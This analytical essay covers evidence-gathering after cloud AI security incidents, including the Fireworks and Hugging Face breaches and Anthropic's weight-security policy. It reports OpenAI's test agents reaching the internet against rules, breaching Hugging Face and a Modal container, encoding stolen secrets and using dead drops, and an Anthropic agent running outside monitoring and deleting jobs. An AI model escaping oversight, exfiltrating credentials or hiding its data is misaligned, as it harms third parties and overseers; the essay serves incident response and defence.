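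The intruder then used these credentials to get into several of Cursor's online business tools, and eventually obtained a credential for publishing in Cursor's marketplace for editor extensions. On 29 October they used it to plant altered copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which reached at most 5,000 users.

In this case, a key that could only read files led to break-ins on thousands of developers' machines, because the files contained other keys. A tenant whose files an intruder has read therefore needs to search them for credentials before it can say how far the damage might extend.

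According to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, which cites Cursor's incident report, the company noticed the unusual activity through its own monitoring. Cursor revoked the key it had given Fireworks and replaced the exposed credentials, but the intruder already had the marketplace credential. Cursor detected the last malicious activity on 1 November.

Either Fireworks intrusion could have exposed the key, but the earlier one seems more likely because it reached stored secrets. Cursor could check this on its own if it had logged every read of the container. If somebody used the key from an unfamiliar address before 23 October, the second intrusion can't have been the source.

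The public had no official explanation for two weeks. Cursor's first notice, published on 30 October and summarised in CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*, dealt with the extension. Early in November, Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, said on a podcast that attackers had apparently used keys stolen from Fireworks to get into Cursor. Stamos called this preliminary, and Infobae noted on 7 November that neither company had confirmed it. Cursor confirmed it on 13 November.

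Phorion and Cursor still disagree about where the tampered extension was hosted. Phorion, a security company that analysed the extension, said it had found it on Open VSX, a public marketplace run by the Eclipse Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). Cursor says that Open VSX was never compromised and that the intruder placed the files in the cache, or temporary store, that feeds Cursor's own marketplace. Editors like Cursor rely on Open VSX for their extensions, so a researcher who received the file through Cursor might easily have assumed it came from Open VSX. The Eclipse Foundation could settle the matter by comparing its stored copy with the tampered one.

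The developers at the end of this chain had some of the best evidence because they could inspect their own machines directly. The extension added the attacker's login key to a file, set itself to restart after a reboot, and tried to reconnect to the attacker's server about every 60 seconds. Developers couldn't have learned from their machines that the attack began at Fireworks, but they could remove the malware without knowing that.

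### Notion's files

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, was in a weaker position than Uber or Cursor because its files were on Fireworks' systems. It used Fireworks to run open models and to sort users' AI requests into categories for a feature called Insights.

Fireworks told Notion about the intrusion on the evening of 2 November, nine days after noticing it. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) reports that the intruder was initially believed to have reached only synthetic test data. On 6 November Fireworks warned that real customer records might have leaked, and the list of affected data was final on 8 November. Notion began telling its customers the next day, 16 days after Fireworks had noticed the intruder.

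Most of that delay came before Notion knew anything. After 2 November, Notion still had to wait for Fireworks to work out what had been on the machines. At first nobody was sure whether the records were real or synthetic, which suggests that Fireworks had no reliable inventory of customer data on its development machines. Engineers often copy real data to such machines to reproduce a problem and then forget about the copies. A customer can't see these copies, and deleting a file in its own account may not remove them.

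On 3 November, when it still believed that no real data was involved, Notion responded to the first warning by cutting its connection to Fireworks and deleting all the files it had stored there. This protected the files from another intruder, but if Notion hadn't had originals elsewhere, it might have lost the best means of checking Fireworks' later list. A tenant in this position should first save the files, or at least their names, sizes and hashes, together with any access logs.

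The leaked records included users' prompts and the AI's answers. Most contained no author names or workspace identifiers, which helped protect privacy but made it harder to tell people whether their conversations had leaked. Notion said the leak affected less than 1% of workspaces. *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch story, gives the figure as about 1% of users rather than workspaces.

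### Where the chain breaks

Notion has a contract with Fireworks but presumably none with the cloud provider whose breach let the intruder in. OpenAI can require CoreWeave to preserve evidence because it rents from CoreWeave directly. Notion would benefit from a similar promise only if Fireworks had obtained one from its own provider and was willing to enforce it for Notion.

The provider may not have known that Notion was involved. It could see which machines the intruder entered and that Fireworks rented them. Fireworks then had to work out which customers' files were on those machines, and Notion had to work out which of its users had written the text. Each company needed the previous one's answer before it could start. The process took about two weeks, with everyone apparently cooperating.

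Fireworks hired Unit 42, the investigation team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and notified the police. Outside investigators make Fireworks' findings more credible and may have led it to correct the bulletin. But Unit 42 works for Fireworks, which decides which findings to share. A customer whose weights were among the "incomplete models" has to trust Fireworks to identify all the affected accounts, and Fireworks has to trust its cloud provider about the intruder's route in the second intrusion.

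Uber and Cursor kept the shared data in storage they controlled and let Fireworks read it there, which other tenants could also do. Neither company prevented the theft, but each could look for evidence in a system that didn't belong to Fireworks. This is harder to arrange for model weights, because a platform has to load a full copy of a model onto its own machines to run it.

### Brev, Rackspace Spot and twelve other platforms

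Fireworks was the first of many. Infobae reports that by early November Wiz had counted 14 platforms for building or hosting AI applications that had reported security incidents since the start of October. Wiz's first list, published on 30 October, included nine of them. It then added Nvidia's Brev, Trigger.dev, Chainstack, kernel.sh and Blacksmith. It also noted unconfirmed rumours about RunPod, which rents out GPUs.

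The intruders mostly went after environment variables, especially the keys that customers use to pay for AI models. Wiz's *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* describes the wave as a series of attacks by AI agents. The platforms Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp reported signs of a "swarm" of agents, but the evidence for a single culprit is weak, because Wiz found no common flaw and couldn't attribute all the intrusions to one group. The count includes only incidents that platforms disclosed, so the real number is probably higher.

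The consequences varied a lot. Zeabur announced that it would close because of its incident. Northflank, which learned of a problem from Wiz on 30 October, asked customers to assume that the intruder had all their environment variables and to replace every credential in them. That was a drastic request to make before the investigation had finished, but it was more useful to customers than saying there was no evidence of access.

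Fireworks advised its customers to revoke their keys with the company that had issued them, because deleting a key from the platform doesn't disable it. It also advised them to check their activity logs for requests they hadn't made. How much they can find this way depends on what the intruder did.

Brev, which sets up GPU machines for developers on several clouds, had unauthorised activity from 4 to 20 October. If an intruder had logged in to a customer's machine, the machine's login records might show it, but only if the machine still existed. Developers often rent a GPU for a few hours and then delete the machine, so one from 4 October could easily have been gone by the 20th, along with its logs. If the intruder had instead read a saved key from the platform's database, the customer's machine would have recorded nothing. Clean logs on the machine therefore couldn't rule out a copied key,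 and the customer could find out only when someone used the key elsewhere.

In November, Rackspace learned from a customer of the intrusion at Rackspace Spot, its service where customers bid for spare servers. At least one customer therefore had enough evidence of its own to raise the alarm before the provider did, much as the State Department had with Microsoft. Other customers can't count on having such evidence, because an intruder who is careless on one customer's machines may copy another customer's data without leaving any sign that customer can see.

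### Following two stolen keys

In LLMjacking, someone uses a stolen AI key to run models at the victim's expense, or resells the access. Customers can measure this misuse quite precisely because the key only works at a company that counts and bills every request.

Wiz traced two companies' keys after an intruder took them from one of the affected platforms. In both cases the first unauthorised request came 30 minutes after the intruder got the credentials. It was a single request from a home internet address, and it came from someone testing several organisations' keys at once. After that the two cases diverged:

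| | First key | Second key |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on the key | None reported | Some |
| Start of heavy use | Fourth day | Seventh day |
| Requests | About 800,000 in 30 hours | About 1.7 million in 13 hours |
| Successful requests | About 90% | More than a million |

Between the test and the heavy use, the first key received 14 to 120 requests a day, which Wiz interprets as checks that it still worked. The heavy use was on Amazon's Bedrock, which runs AI models for customers, and it stopped when the company fixed the problem. The second key turned up in what looked like a resale pool, where one address sent all the requests. The same program, with the same version number, had examined both keys beforehand. The two cases together cost more than $100,000 at list prices.

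The quiet period is the most useful part for an investigator. An owner who noticed the first test would have had several days to revoke the key before the expensive use began. A few dozen extra requests a day would go unnoticed in the traffic of a busy application, but they should stand out if the key has a single job and is normally used from a fixed address. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that Google's researchers saw one group of thieves test keys with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts.

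The first test might also help to date the theft. If thieves generally test a key within half an hour, the first unfamiliar request in a tenant's log gives a good estimate of when the platform leaked it, and the tenant can compare this with the platform's account of the incident. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and a more patient thief could wait for months. The comparison also works only if the tenant gave each platform a separate key, because otherwise the tenant can't tell which platform leaked it.

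Bills are a cruder signal. Google's researchers and its security subsidiary Mandiant describe a case in which a thief made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. That is about $2 per request, compared with roughly 6 cents per successful request in Wiz's two cases. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of the damage, because prices depend on the model and the amount of input and output text. The thief was supplying a service called Jet Night, which advertises unlimited access to leading models for about $60 a month.

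Some smaller customers noticed in the same way. After the attack on OpenCode on 16 October, users reported unauthorised charges of a few hundred to more than a thousand dollars, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). OpenCode warned them the next day but had not explained how the attackers got in. Users could work out their losses from the AI companies' invoices without OpenCode's help.

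None of this works for stolen weights, because no company bills the owner when a thief runs a copy on other machines. The owners of the incomplete models at Fireworks may never see a suspicious log entry, even if someone uses the copies every day.

### A shortage of investigators

A tenant that doubts its provider's account of an incident can hire its own investigators, but they were hard to get in October 2026. A Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, reported in *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (The Business Times, 2026), found that most had seen a sharp rise in breaches, which many put at 30% to 100%. Wiz reported three times as many requests to investigate suspected breaches. On 29 October, the Israeli company Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the first half of the year.

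Customers of a hosting platform have the most trouble finding a forensic firm, because one intrusion there creates many victims who all need help in the same week. The platform learns of the intrusion first and can hire a firm first, as Fireworks did with Unit 42. Notion found out nine days later, at the beginning of November, when several of the large firms were already fully booked. A tenant without its own forensic staff could arrange in advance for a firm to respond within a fixed time. Otherwise, it may still be looking for one when its logs expire or the platform reinstalls the machines.

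## The Hugging Face and Modal intrusions of July 2026

Hugging Face, a platform for publishing and storing AI models and datasets, did much of its own forensic work after a break-in in July 2026, with help from outside specialists. AI agents under test at OpenAI had reached systems outside the company, including Hugging Face's servers and an application on Modal, a cloud platform for AI work. Details in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* suggest that some of the affected Hugging Face servers ran on Amazon's EC2, which would make Hugging Face a tenant as well as a provider. According to the published reports, the agents got into accounts, containers and rented machines, but never into the hosts underneath. Hugging Face could therefore read most of the relevant logs without asking anyone.

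### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits AI with discovering the break-in. The company uses a language model to separate real threats from everyday noise in the alerts from its security tools, and a combination of these alerts pointed to the intrusion.

According to noze, several security tools raised alerts during the intrusion, but Hugging Face's system rated them too low, so nobody connected them in time. OpenAI's technical report dates the first leak of secrets from a Hugging Face server to 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The agents' last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face had cut their network access. They had been inside for almost 58 hours, mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

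### Reading 17,600 actions

The most useful logs came from the application on Modal, which the agents had used as a staging point. Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while they were stopping the intrusion. According to the company's summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face then worked out which commands the agents had run and compared them with its own logs from its dataset-processing servers, API and containers. This produced a list of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

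Having both sets of logs helps a lot, because the commands show what the intruder tried to do and the server's logs can show whether it worked. Copying this method is risky for other victims, since taking logs from someone else's machine without permission may itself be a crime. It is safer to go through the machine's owner or the police.

The agents had also encoded much of the data they sent. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets, and that Hugging Face found four times as many after it reproduced the agents' key. A company that stopped after the simple search would have left three quarters of the stolen passwords and keys working.

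A person would need about 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to read the whole list at one minute per action. Hugging Face used AI models to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, which noze identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with publicly available weights, and ran it on its own infrastructure. Running it there also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company.

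Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argued afterwards that defenders need access to nearly the best models within hours or even minutes (WTOP News, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, 2026). But a model that decodes attack tools for anyone who claims to be an investigator would also help attackers, and Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. Hugging Face advises choosing and testing a model before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise advises security teams to plan for refusals.

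For most AI companies, "our own infrastructure" means rented machines. A tenant can analyse its logs there if the suspect is an outsider, but should do it elsewhere if it suspects the provider's staff.

Some of the AI's results are easier to check than others. Correct decoding turns gibberish into readable commands, and anyone can confirm that a listed credential exists. But deciding whether an action was a decoy takes judgement, and a model could mislabel a real theft as a decoy. I expect investigators to check those labels by hand, at least for the most sensitive files.

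### From the first notice to the full timeline

Hugging Face published its first notice three days after the intrusion ended. By then it had found and closed the route the intruder used to get in. It didn't yet know who was behind the attack or whether the intruder had reached any customer's or partner's data. It suspected an autonomous AI system but couldn't tell which model was running it.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July. By then the company had concluded that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test OpenAI had set them, and had read records of searches on the dataset server. It found no effect on other customers' models or datasets. According to noze, Hugging Face's network flow logs ruled out bulk copying, and its published software still matched the expected fingerprints.

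Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns against reading too much into such findings. Data could have left even if the logs that Hugging Face reviewed contain no bulk transfer. OpenAI's August report lists four private repositories of Hugging Face's code among the agents' downloads. Source code usually takes up little space, so copying it may not look like a bulk transfer.

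A threat intelligence company could check a small part of Hugging Face's timeline against its own records, because it had automatically copied 510 files from two of the public Hugging Face repositories where the agents had stored files. The copied files include the agents' tools and the output of their commands. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article about the find, the uploads span 8 hours and 36 minutes of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

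### OpenAI's half of the evidence

Hugging Face learned who was responsible only because OpenAI told it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. At that point, neither company knew that the intruders were OpenAI's own agents.

Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual identity-related commands, the kind that a control-plane log records. OpenAI traced the commands to the agents, then found an account with an outside storage service where the agents had kept files. It preserved the files before removing them from public view. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials in the files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them.

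Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of these credentials because of its own incident. It had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers. Any one match might have been a coincidence, since several criminals can obtain the same leaked password, but together they left little doubt that both companies were investigating the same intrusion.

This was a lucky way to find an attacker. Hugging Face had the server's name in its evidence, but the name was of little use unless someone recognised it. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the FBI, which could perhaps have traced the agents to OpenAI, though probably not within a week.

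OpenAI had some of the evidence much earlier. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team had noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet against the rules. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a related incident in early July didn't understand what these signs meant. A victim can't see such warnings inside another company, so it has to rely on that company to check its own logs and come forward.

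### Modal and its customer

Hugging Face's first write-up placed the agents' staging point on "a third-party provider's infrastructure", according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Readers could easily have read this as saying that the agents had hacked the provider. Reuters identified the provider as Modal, and Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, objected. Bubna explains in Nolan's *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (2026) that a Modal customer had published an application that let anyone on the internet run code. Hugging Face agrees in its revised write-up that Modal's infrastructure was not compromised, Fortune (2026) reports.

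Modal adds in its statement that the agents ran code inside that customer's container and affected no other customer's work. Customers can open such an application to everyone, but Modal never does this by default, and it offers login checks, network limits and monitoring. Under shared responsibility, the customer is at fault for leaving an application open, while Modal would have been at fault if the agents had escaped the container.

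The customer could check the first half of Modal's account against its own code and settings. It could also settle whether the application was protected by a weak key, as Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, or needed no login at all, as Modal says. If the application logged incoming requests, the customer could look up when the agents arrived and what they submitted.

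The customer couldn't check whether the agents had escaped its container, because any traces of an escape would be on Modal's hosts. Normally the customer would have to rely on the provider's account. In this case OpenAI also had records of its agents' commands and reasoning, which would presumably contain signs of any escape onto Modal's hosts. OpenAI reports that the agents gained full control inside the customer's container and that this did not compromise Modal's underlying platform.

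Modal's account is quite believable because two companies with their own evidence agree with it, and neither has an obvious reason to protect Modal. However, OpenAI also cites Modal's assurance on this point, so the accounts aren't fully independent. There seems to be no outside report on what Modal's hosts recorded.

No single company had the whole picture:

| Who | Evidence it held | What it couldn't establish alone |
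|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Logs of its servers, API and network, and some of the agents' commands | Who was running the agents |
| OpenAI | Its agents' commands and reasoning, and its own security logs | What Hugging Face's servers recorded |
| Modal | Its hosts and its customer's account records | What the agents did after leaving the application |
| Modal's customer | Its application's code, settings and any request logs | Whether anyone had got out of the container |

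Modal's customer had the least evidence, even though, according to the accounts, its application was at fault. A tenant in that position should save its request logs and a copy of the container before taking the application offline, because it may need them to show what it was and wasn't responsible for.

### What OpenAI has published

By the end of July, Hugging Face had published far more than OpenAI. Its report ran to 23 pages, while the update OpenAI issued alongside it had seven bullet points, according to Fortune. Fortune also described heavy pressure on OpenAI from security researchers and executives to release more. OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's report and promised its own account within weeks. When Nolan asked about Modal, OpenAI referred to its public blog post.

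OpenAI gave a detailed talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and published its technical report on 26 August. It also let researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate separately. They spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), and published their own report the same day as OpenAI's.

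I think this answered most of the criticism. OpenAI admitted that it had missed warnings and published a minute-by-minute timeline. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the METR and Redwood investigation as one of the models' alignment, meaning why they behaved as they did, which is different from checking whether OpenAI found every system the agents had entered. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's main findings, but OpenAI's report describes CrowdStrike as retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers, so victims can't assume they will see the underlying work. The technical report also doesn't name the storage service where the agents kept their files, calling it "Organization 1".

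The search then grew well beyond Hugging Face. By early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and was searching about 50 petabytes of data to establish how far the activity extended, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026). Transferring that much data over a single 10-gigabit-per-second link would take about 15 months. Some of the organisations may have had no other way to find out, particularly if they kept few logs or the agents had used a valid password.

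### Why the investigators got further than at Microsoft or Oracle

Two weeks after the intrusion ended, Hugging Face could explain how the agents had got in, where they had gone and which customer data they had reached. By contrast, Microsoft still doesn't know how attackers obtained its signing key, and Oracle never publicly explained the theft of its login records.

The agents used Hugging Face's own software, containers and credentials, so the company's logs covered most of what they did. If the break-in had been on one of Amazon's hosts, Hugging Face would have needed Amazon's records, just as Microsoft's customers had needed records from Microsoft.

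It also helped that Hugging Face began investigating within days, while its logs still existed, whereas Microsoft was looking for a theft that might have been years old. OpenAI then cooperated, and phoned Hugging Face to ask it to cancel the stolen passwords, which an ordinary thief wouldn't have done. Hugging Face could probably have worked out what it had lost from its own systems, but without OpenAI's help it might never have learned who took it.

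Hugging Face's own customers had much less information. A company that kept private weights there could replace its access tokens and review recent activity on its account, as Hugging Face advised. But the agents had worked partly with Hugging Face's internal credentials, and a customer's account history might not include actions taken with those. The company had to rely on Hugging Face for assurance that nobody had accessed its weights, much as Oracle's customers had to rely on Oracle.

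## The dispute over Anthropic's compute providers

Hugging Face's customers had to take the company's word that nobody had copied their private weights. Anthropic has a similar problem on a much larger scale. Its February 2026 risk report lists the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it in AI, among the places where it serves its Claude models.

Unlike most tenants, Anthropic has published a list of the groups it expects to stop from stealing its model weights. The list includes corporate espionage teams. In November 2025 a critic argued online that Anthropic probably couldn't stop these teams if they worked for the companies that host its weights. Anthropic employees replied, and much of the argument was about whether a provider's staff count as "insiders".

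### What Anthropic promised

The promise was in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks that took effect on 14 May 2025. The policy included the "ASL-3 Security Standard" (ASL stands for AI Safety Level) for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons, such as biological ones. Anthropic first applied the standard that month, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution.

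According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope were hacktivists, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams, "internal employees", and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic excluded states that specifically target it, and about ten other groups with state-level resources that can develop new attacks from unknown software flaws. In a footnote, it also excluded "sophisticated" insiders.

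The critic reasoned in five steps:

1. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Claude is available in many regions of all three clouds, so its weights are probably in many ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at a provider could get a team to the right servers, for example by having someone alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine.
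4. A server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a competent team with unlimited physical access could copy them from memory.
5. Anthropic was therefore probably not protected against a group it had promised to be protected against.

The critic didn't expect such a theft. They estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year. They complained that Anthropic wasn't doing something it had promised to do, though they didn't think it was being especially reckless.

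### Could a provider's people copy the weights?

Some replies argued that providers have strong reasons not to steal a customer's weights. Theft would almost certainly be a crime, executives could go to prison, and a cloud company caught doing it would lose the trust of its other customers. The critic answered that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests despite similar risks and, in their view, with less to gain. The risks make an attempt by a large provider unlikely, but they don't show that it would fail.

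A more technical reply was that providers have other controls that compensate for imperfect isolation. One participant understood that Claude's weights ran inside a locked-down environment that received decryption keys only when it needed them, in buildings designed to guard against dishonest staff. The participant also pointed out that these companies host Top Secret computing for the US government, so they presumably have some of the best defences against insiders.

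The classified work is good evidence that the companies know how to build such a facility, but much weaker evidence about the buildings that hold Claude. Classified clouds are separate from the ordinary regions where most customers rent machines, and the critic thought Claude ran mainly in those regions. The locked-down environment was also a guess from outside Anthropic.

Another participant cited Amazon's claim that nobody on its staff can log in to a Nitro host or read a customer's memory. This is a strong answer to the idea that an executive could walk up to a server and log in, but a weaker one to the idea that a team at the server could attach its own equipment to read the memory. The critic noted that Anthropic had published a paper on what data centres would need to resist physical attacks, and that many of the measures weren't yet standard practice.

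Nobody settled the technical question. The participant who raised the other controls complained that the critic had not shown that any specific control was inadequate. The critic replied that most security experts would expect a team with unlimited physical access to succeed, and offered to bet at 2 to 1 on what an independent expert would conclude. Anthropic's deputy chief of information security wrote that ASL-3 protections applied everywhere Anthropic deployed its models, including its providers' clouds, but couldn't discuss specific partners.

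The critic seems more likely to be right about a skilled team with an executive's support and plenty of time. The other controls work much better against a technician acting alone, because colleagues, cameras and work orders all limit how long one person can spend with an open server.

### Who counts as an insider

Anthropic also answered that it had never promised to stop this kind of theft. The deputy security chief later replied briefly that the May 2025 policy change dealt with the critic's concern. According to Anthropic (2026), the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" before the change, and afterwards excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

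The footnote defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has "persistent access" to "systems that process model weights", or who can request access for a limited time. A basic insider has neither and remains in scope. A data centre technician who repairs GPU servers fits the definition of a sophisticated insider well, because the technician has access to these systems or can get it by opening a repair ticket.

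But the definition applies only to an "insider", and the policy doesn't define that word. There are at least three ways to read it:

| Who is an insider? | A provider's technician or executive | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff | An outsider | Anthropic promised protection, unless another exclusion applies |
| Anyone with access to the systems | A sophisticated insider | Anthropic promised nothing |
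| Anyone with authorised access to the weights | Usually an outsider | Anthropic promised protection against most of them |

The first reading fits the text best, because Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees". In the policy's changelog, reprinted in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic justified the exclusion partly by the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of stealing a model. The critic estimated that adding everyone with suitable access at the providers would bring the number of sophisticated insiders to 2,000 or 3,000, rather than the 50 to 100 that most readers would have assumed. If that estimate is roughly right, the second reading undermines Anthropic's reason for the exclusion.

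There is also a case for the second reading, because a provider's technician, like an employee, has a legitimate reason to be near the machines. This makes both hard to defend against. Another Anthropic employee in the discussion thought it natural to group the two and cited the US government's general guidance on insider threats.

That employee preferred the third reading. They had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people authorised to access the weights, and even after asking colleagues they didn't know why the policy referred to systems. On this reading, provider staff who can physically reach the machines but have no permission to access the weights are back in scope. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against such staff, but said they didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' security.

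Anthropic's staff said both that the policy didn't cover a theft backed by a provider's executives and that it did cover most provider staff, who couldn't succeed at one. Both could be true if "insider" included the executives but not the technicians, but that distinction is hard to find in the published wording.

Anthropic would have been better served by a different exclusion, which covered about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that are capable of developing new attacks from unknown flaws. The critic dismissed this exclusion because a provider wouldn't need such an attack to copy memory from a server in its own building, but the exclusion depends on what a group is capable of, not on the method it uses. Google certainly has the money and the researchers, and Amazon and Microsoft probably do too. Anthropic excluded these groups on the grounds that its model wouldn't add much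 to their ability to do harm, which is plausible for companies with powerful models of their own.

This would cover a theft ordered by Google's management, but not a technician who steals weights to sell them or a smaller GPU company with no such research team. Anthropic's promise under the 2025 policy therefore probably did extend to many provider employees. Whether it broke that promise depends on its partners' security, which it hasn't described in enough detail for outsiders to judge.

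### Preventing, noticing and proving

"Anthropic is secure against its providers" could mean that a theft would fail, that someone would notice it, or that Anthropic could afterwards prove who did it. The participants often treated these as a single claim, though they need different kinds of protection.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic lists ten controls meant to protect model weights. Most of them work against someone who comes in through Anthropic's own accounts or devices. For example, an employee who wants access to the weights needs a second employee's approval, privileged users have to log in again every hour, and only approved devices can connect. A technician who opens a server bypasses these checks. Another control stops anyone from writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's security perimeter, but it relies on a policy system that the cloud provider operates.

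A limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights looks like the most useful control for noticing a theft. In the announcement of its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic explained that because the weights are so large, transferring them under such a limit takes long enough to give security staff time to notice the unusual traffic and block it. Anthropic hopes eventually to set the limits so low that even an intruder who has taken over much of its systems would struggle to finish before being detected. But the limits do not affect a team that copies memory onto a portable drive and carries it out of the building, because that data never passes through the limited connection.

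Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have security equivalent to its own. The ASL-3 report mentions controls including insider-threat protection, access approval, penetration tests and audit logs. These would help the provider catch a dishonest technician. The published list doesn't include a right for Anthropic to read the logs, though Anthropic's private contracts may.

The chances differ a great deal between the two kinds of thief:

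| | Technician acting alone | Executive with a skilled team |
|---|---|---|
| Would the controls prevent it? | Probably, if the provider supervises work on its servers | Probably not, because the executive can relax the supervision |
| Would anyone notice? | Quite likely the provider, less likely Anthropic | Perhaps only a colleague who objects |
| Could Anthropic prove it? | Yes, if the provider shares its records | Only with a witness, a leaked copy or records seized by the police |

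Detecting theft matters even when nobody can prevent it, because the fear of being caught deters large companies. In the critic's hypothetical example, 30% of a company's share price depends on having the best model, and stolen weights raise the chance of having it by 10 percentage points. The theft is then worth about 3% of the company's value (0.3 × 0.1). If the chance of being caught is 10%, the company gains on average unless being caught would cost it more than 30% of its value. At a 50% chance, that threshold falls to 6%. The example leaves out the prospect of prison, which would deter the executives personally.

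Proof is the hardest of the three. The critic doubted that Anthropic had access to the cameras or to tamper-proof records of who had approached its servers. Even with such records, Anthropic could do little to confirm that the servers were where the provider said. If a copy of Claude leaked, it wouldn't show which host the weights came from.

Decoys could help a little. Anthropic's ASL-3 plans from October 2024 included fake model weights as bait for intruders. If Anthropic gave each provider a different fake file, a decoy that later surfaced would point to one company. But a thief who copied the working model from a server's memory would avoid the bait.

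Even Anthropic's own records are sometimes incomplete. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, describes how an employee's AI agents ran outside Anthropic's monitoring on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff discovered the agents because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

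### Anthropic's position in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 to separate what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Under the July version, Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections but "cannot make guarantees" against attackers who keep adapting. Anthropic moved the list of attackers in and out of scope from the policy to its risk report.

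The February report still includes corporate espionage among the threats Anthropic protects against, and still excludes sophisticated insiders. It defines these insiders almost exactly as before and doesn't specify whether they include a provider's staff. The employee who preferred the third reading had promised to push for clearer wording, but the report doesn't have it.

Anthropic's stated reason for the exclusion changed. In May 2025 it argued that protection against sophisticated insiders wasn't warranted, because a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards was more likely than theft to give many people access to an unguarded model. In February 2026 it wrote that defending against such insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The second explanation is more candid and more useful for judging the risk.

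The August report reportedly keeps the same scope. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic wrote that no leading AI developer, including itself, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with new attack methods. Anthropic expects the problem to get harder as it adds computing capacity from providers "at uneven security maturity", which suggests it no longer treats its hosts as equally secure. It also expects theft to become more attractive as it closes other ways of extracting its models' capabilities. Anthropic withheld caveats on six of the ten controls, so outsiders can't tell how well they work.

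For the most dangerous future models, Anthropic recommends that all developers in the industry be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access can't use a model to cause a catastrophe. Their safeguards should restrict employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic makes no matching recommendation about the CEO of a company that hosts the model's weights.

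It does address rival developers, which include several of Anthropic's hosts. If an enforced safety regime covered all of them, they "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". This makes sense if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, because a rival under the same rules would have to guard a stolen model as carefully as its own. The regime would not reduce Anthropic's commercial losses from the theft. A technician who sold the weights to a criminal group would also still be a threat, even if the technician's employer had agreed to every rule.

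### RAND's security levels

For models of this kind, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". This refers to a scale that RAND, an American research institute, published in 2024. It ranks a developer's security by the attackers it could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders |
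| SL4 | Leading states in their routine operations |
| SL5 | Leading states in their top-priority operations |

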